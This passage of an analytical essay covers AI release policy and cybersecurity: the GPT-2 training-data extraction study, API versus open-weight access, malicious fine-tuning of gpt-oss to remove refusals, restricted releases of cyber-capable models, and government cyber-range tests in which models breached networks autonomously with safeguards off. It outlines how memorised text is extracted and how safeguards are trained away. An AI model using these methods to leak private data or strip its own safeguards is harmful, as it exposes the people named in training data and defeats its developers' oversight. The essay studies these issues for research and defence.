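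Herbert-Voss's complaint is about what monitoring can achieve. Neither account has Herbert-Voss arguing that OpenAI should have published the weights or kept the model to itself. Herbert-Voss responded by working on defence. OpenAI moved some way in the same direction in its 2024 comment, where it predicted that the most advanced capabilities of the time would "eventually proliferate widely". It recommended preparing society for misuse, for instance by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to models to improve their defences.

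### Extracting training data

While at OpenAI, Herbert-Voss also co-wrote *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), which shows what outsiders can learn about a model without its weights. The researchers tried to make GPT-2 reproduce text from its training data word for word. According to the paper's contribution statement, Herbert-Voss helped propose the question, define the attacker's abilities, and write the code and the paper.

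They first had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages, a third of them from an empty prompt, a third with extra randomness at the start, and a third from a few words of text found online. They then had to pick out the memorised passages. A natural clue is perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model. A model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability p, and over n tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p).

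If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token one hundredth, the perplexity is 100. Memorised text should have low perplexity, but dull text, such as "I love you" repeated many times, also does. Carlini and colleagues used perplexity alone to choose some of the passages they checked, and only 9% of those from an empty prompt were memorised.

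The researchers compared how easily GPT-2 predicted a passage with a second measure, such as how well zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, could compress it. Zlib compresses repetitive text well but not random characters, so if GPT-2 easily predicts a random string, that string was probably in its training data. With this comparison and prompts from the internet, 67% of the selected passages were memorised. Across all 18 combinations of prompts and measures, the researchers checked 1,800 candidates and found 604 different memorised texts. Of these, 46 were non-news texts that named individuals, and 16 contained private people's contact details.

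| Step | What the researchers needed |
|---|---|
| Generating passages | The model's outputs and some control over how it chose words |
| Measuring perplexity | The probabilities the model gave to each token |
| Comparing with a smaller GPT-2 | Token probabilities from a second model |
| Comparing with zlib | The passage itself, plus GPT-2's token probabilities |
| Searching for the text online | Outputs only |
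| Confirming a match | OpenAI's help, since it had never published the training data |

Carlini and colleagues could in principle have done all this through an API that returned token probabilities, because no step required the weights. They even found at least one memorised text using GPT-3's outputs alone, among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published. But the open release of GPT-2 probably helped a lot. Nobody charged them per request or limited how many passages they generated, and the staged release had left smaller versions of the model to compare with. The limits on queries and detail that Herbert-Voss recommended in 2018 would have hindered the study.

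Later work found that the problem was larger. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that the original attack verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, but argues that such attacks had worked better than anyone could confirm at the time. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a related attack that made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times more often than in normal use. Withholding the weights therefore does not keep a model's training data private.

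### Objections to API-only access

Some research requires access to the weights, such as studying how a model stores a memorised phone number or whether further training can remove it. An API also makes it hard to repeat a study. OpenAI advertised that it was "constantly upgrading" its technology, which is good for customers, but a researcher who finds a flaw may not be able to test the same model a year later. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a discussion about GPT-3, treats it as an open question how to allocate access while balancing security, replicability and fairness.

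By September 2020, OpenAI's academic access programme had received tens of thousands of applications and admitted very few applicants, giving priority to work on fairness and representation. These are worthwhile subjects, but OpenAI was choosing which questions outsiders could study about its own product. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, warns more generally that closed systems concentrate power in a few rich companies. Solaiman also sees advantages in APIs, which let researchers work with a model while its maker tracks use and limits requests.

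Other developers objected by building their own models. In 2020 Connor Leahy, who had kept a GPT-2 replica private the year before, was chatting online with other enthusiasts about an open-source version of GPT-3. Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* says he jokingly suggested that they "give OpenAI a run for their money". The group became EleutherAI, which published the open-weight models GPT-Neo and GPT-J. GPT-J had only 6 billion parameters, but it solved about 11% of the Codex paper's programming problems, on which GPT-3 had scored zero. Codex was still well ahead of GPT-J, but by 2021 anyone could download a model that was better at writing code than the one OpenAI had put behind an API the year before.

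OpenAI's best reply is the case of the state-linked hackers, whom it could cut off only because it had kept the weights. The case also shows that an API can reveal some of the highly skilled groups that forum monitoring had missed in 2019. It is weaker evidence that the hackers did less damage afterwards, because OpenAI did not report in its comment what they did next, and by 2024 they had other models to choose from. In the same comment, OpenAI acknowledged that open weights help academics study how models work, let people run models on their own devices and make models easier to adapt. It concluded that the United States needed both kinds of release.

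## Open-weight models and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a large language model for the first time since GPT-2. The model, gpt-oss, came in two sizes, and OpenAI put both online at the same time. Eight months later Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In November 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research that only approved customers can use.

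| | gpt-oss | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Anyone | About 50 organisations | A few approved customers at first, then a wider approved group |
| What the maker can monitor | Only what users make public | Partners' use of the model | Customers' use, through accounts with strict sign-on rules |
| What the maker can undo | Nothing | A partner's access, or the whole service | A customer's access, or the whole service |

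### gpt-oss and the simulated attacker

OpenAI delayed releasing model weights in 2019, but in 2025 it relied on testing instead. Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals, or train it to be better at something harmful. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepted that assessing an open-weight release should therefore include testing the altered versions that a malicious group could feasibly make, and its researchers made some of these versions themselves.

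Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained gpt-oss on them with web access, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

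Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" in both fields on its scale for dangerous capabilities. gpt-oss may have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology, but another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the altered model did not reach High, and Wallace and colleagues report that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

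This was a harder test than any OpenAI described for GPT-2. The company used its own training software, which is better than almost any attacker's, so the result is probably close to the most anyone could have achieved with gpt-oss in 2025. It is a poorer guide to later years, because the weights will still be available after training methods and the software around models improve.

The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. If every developer may publish a model slightly better than the best one available, many small improvements can add up to a large one, and no single release will appear to have caused it. Grover's makers reasoned in much the same way when they published their largest model in 2019.

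As with GPT-2, OpenAI published a risk study and eventually released the weights openly. This time it did not wait between releasing the different model sizes, so it lost the chance to see how people used a weaker version first.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A data leak in March 2026 revealed that Mythos existed, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. The company had found that the model could, with little human steering, discover zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. In many cases it could also write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. In the model's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Mythos #2*, Anthropic gave these abilities as its reason for restricting access. It gave priority to companies and open-source projects that would use the model to secure their own systems, and said it was improving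 its monitoring to respond quickly to misuse.

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) puts the number of organisations at roughly 50.

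GPT-2's research partners studied the model to help OpenAI decide whether to publish it. Glasswing's partners had the more practical job of finding and fixing software flaws before anyone else had a similar model. Such a delay can do some good even if the maker learns nothing new about its model. Anthropic kept the delay and the chosen partners from GPT-2's release, but dropped the smaller public versions and the eventual release of the weights.

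The partners did use the time. Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic counted more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects, as Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. But someone has to check each one and write a fix. If checking took two hours per report, which is only a guess, 23,000 reports would take one person about 25 working years. Schneier noted in April that security contractors had agreed with 89% of the severity ratings they reviewed, but that Anthropic had not shown how many false alarms the model produced before anyone filtered its output. Similar models had reported plausible-sounding flaws in code that was already correct.

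Anthropic's lead was brief. On 13 May, Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos. Anyone could already use GPT-5.5, although with OpenAI's safeguards.

On 9 June Anthropic released a public model of the Mythos class, Claude Fable 5. Its head of product management for research told Fortune (2026) that the company now had more confidence in its guardrails. Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* explains that these guardrails pass requests in high-risk areas, such as cybersecurity or biology, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had therefore staged the release by strength of safeguards, giving access to trusted users first and the public later. This only works while the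 developer keeps the weights private, because anyone who can download a model can run it without the fallback.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, its fourth cybersecurity model of the year. Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI offers a separate product because security researchers test a server by trying to break into it, and a general model that refuses to help attackers also refuses much of this work. OpenAI trains its Cyber models to refuse less. OpenAI (2026) says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

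OpenAI sorts approved users by purpose. Its Daybreak Blue programme covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, while Daybreak Red covers simulated attacks. At launch only some Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI planned to admit the others within weeks. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a directory entry, adds that Red customers must use single sign-on with a second proof of identity, which makes it harder for an outsider to use an approved account. OpenAI will also shut down an earlier restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber Preview, in February 2027, which it could not do with gpt-oss because users can run their own copies of that model.

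The early results explain the caution. Researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many Linux exploits as a July study produced with GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of the strongest models for such work.

OpenAI still widens access in steps, as it did with GPT-2, but each step now extends access to another group of customers, and OpenAI no longer expects the last step to be publication. Rivals have adopted similar arrangements. Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the cyber guardrails, and Glasswing gives approved users capabilities that Anthropic's public models may block.

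### What Herbert-Voss said in 2026

*AI's Hacking Skills Are Approaching an 'Inflection Point'*, a WIRED article from January, describes how RunSybil's product, Sybil, found a flaw in a customer's use of GraphQL, a system through which applications request data. The flaw exposed confidential information, and finding it took reasoning across several connected systems. RunSybil then found the same flaw elsewhere before anyone had publicly described it. A digest of the article quotes a speaker it does not name, possibly Herbert-Voss or co-founder Vlad Ionescu, as calling the discovery "a step change" in models' capabilities.

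Herbert-Voss was more guarded at Black Hat Asia on 24 April, 17 days after the Mythos announcement. According to the fullest account, a paraphrase in the summary of a Dark Reading article, Herbert-Voss pushed back against predictions that language models would soon carry out devastating attacks by themselves, and compared the moment to the arrival of fuzzing in the 2000s.

A fuzzer is a program that finds bugs by feeding another program random inputs and recording which ones make it crash. Fuzzers found far more bugs than people had found by reading code, but many crashes were harmless or had the same cause, and an expert had to work out which ones mattered. Software makers also began using fuzzers routinely to find bugs before release. If language models are like fuzzers, they will produce a large number of findings that both attackers and defenders can use, and skilled people will remain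 scarce.

Herbert-Voss thought that models like Mythos greatly speed up the discovery of bugs and can combine several exploits without help, but that people still have to confirm the findings and judge their real-world effect. Herbert-Voss also thought that Mythos had made major gains only on shallow, low-severity bugs.

According to the talk, the time from a bug to a working exploit fell from five months in 2023 to ten hours in 2026, a factor of about 365. The summary does not explain how this was measured or whether it is an average. On the 2023 figure, a company that takes 30 days to install a patch after a flaw becomes known would finish four months before the exploit appears, but on the 2026 figure it would be exposed for more than 29 days. Patching a little faster would not fix this, so the company would need to find flaws before they become known or have other defences that hold when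 one fails. Herbert-Voss recommended having other defences, and saw the rise of AI attacks as a chance to adopt the layered defences that the industry should have had long ago.

The judgement about shallow bugs is the most open to question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Mythos was clearly better at writing exploits. It could often turn a flaw into a way to run an attacker's own code, which earlier models could rarely do. The advance in finding flaws was less certain because every available benchmark had become too easy, though Epoch AI saw a huge spike in the number of vulnerabilities that Glasswing companies discovered. Cimpanu's headline figure of thousands of critical bugs, a month after the talk, is also hard to reconcile with "low-severity". However, a shallow bug can still be critical if it is easy to find and nobody had looked.

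Herbert-Voss had commercial reasons to lean either way, since an Anthropic-linked fund had invested in RunSybil and RunSybil sells expertise built around models.

### The UK tests

Seven months later the AI Security Institute published results relevant to the talk's main claim. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model tries to get from a first foothold to a final target. In April Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones. The institute reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

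That network was small and weakly defended. The institute then built harder ones, and the most difficult, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no route planted by its designers. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in December both OpenAI models got through it in every completed run without human help. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its last run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs are not many, but a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all 12 only about 3% of the time.

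The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so members of the public using the same models would get refusals. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

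These results weaken Herbert-Voss's case against fully autonomous attacks. In a break-in, the model can often check whether a step worked by whether it gained access, so nobody has to sort real findings from false ones. Human judgement seems to matter more for a defender with a thousand reports to rank than for an attacker who needs one way in. The talk was about Mythos and the models available in April, though, and rapid change since then is not evidence that Herbert-Voss misjudged them.

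The part of the talk about layered defences has held up better. The institute tested the models on an empty network that could not raise an alarm, so the test does not show how often the models would have got through with defenders at work. Herbert-Voss argued in 2019 that attackers and testers should look at whole systems, and that argument applies to this test as well.

### The dispute over open weights

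The Mythos announcement revived the argument about whether anyone should publish the weights of such models. Others have argued at length about open weights, Project Glasswing and OpenAI's release policy, but Herbert-Voss does not appear to have taken a public position on any of them.

Supporters of open models base their case on what defenders need. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same class of tools that attackers can use, and that otherwise a few rich organisations would hold those tools. Hugging Face hosts open models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the practical case is good. A hospital investigating a break-in may not be allowed to send its records to another company's servers. A public model may also refuse to examine malicious code, and someone with the weights can change that. Hugging Face recommends agents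 that work partly under human direction and advises against fully autonomous ones, which is close to Herbert-Voss's view of where people are still needed.

The same freedom helps attackers, who can remove a published model's safeguards unobserved, and the maker cannot recall the weights. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, replies that far more people could download a model like Mythos than could run it, because it needs very expensive hardware. He argues that publishing one would make the best attackers better without giving every teenager the same capability. Lambert concedes that cyber abuse might be a red line, beyond which releasing the weights becomes morally grey.

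AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* makes an argument that does not fit well with Lambert's. AISLE, a security company, tested small, cheap open-weight models on the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos, and the models reproduced much of the same analysis. The company concluded that the advantage lies in the expert system around a model. This makes restricting Mythos look less useful, but if cheap models can do much of the work, expensive hardware is not much of a barrier either. AISLE's test was also easier than the original task, because analysing a known flaw is simpler than searching a large program for an unknown one.

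Restricting a model's release also has a drawback. In April, Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic's decision put unusual power in the hands of one company, even though Anthropic said it was consulting the US government. Anthropic chose which firms could repair their software first. A small business whose supplier was not among the 50 had no say in that choice and could not know what the partners had found in the programs it used.

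Whether restriction is worth that drawback depends on how much time it gives defenders. In 2025 the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, and the AI Security Institute later measured a smaller gap. It warned that it could not predict from its data, which ran to February 2026, whether open models would match the jump that came with Mythos and GPT-5.5. In late June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had closed the gap. A month later, Willison (2026) wrote that the open-weight model Kimi K3 could match the leading closed models. If Uren and Willison are right, Glasswing's partners had a head start of about three months, less than the four to seven that Shevlane credited to the staged release of GPT-2. Three months is still enough to repair a lot of software if people are available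 to do it.

Saxe concludes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that defenders should put AI agents throughout their networks before attackers automate their own work. Herbert-Voss's stated views support this position best. The worry Herbert-Voss described to Goldman was already about widely available models. In the March interview, according to TBPN Digest's summary, Herbert-Voss expected hacking to get no harder even if AI learns to write safer code, and thought that speed would decide the contest. If so, defenders need good tools early, which they could get from a programme like Glasswing or from open weights.

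The remarks on human judgement support a narrower point against both camps, since neither downloading a model nor having an approved account will help an organisation that has nobody to interpret the results. The view that Mythos improved mainly at finding shallow bugs makes the danger in April look smaller and weakens the case for restricting the model, but Herbert-Voss does not draw that conclusion in any account of the talk. Herbert-Voss's statements give no guidance on whether the strongest models should stay unpublished because released weights cannot be recalled, how much access outside researchers should have, or whether companies should choose which defenders get access first.
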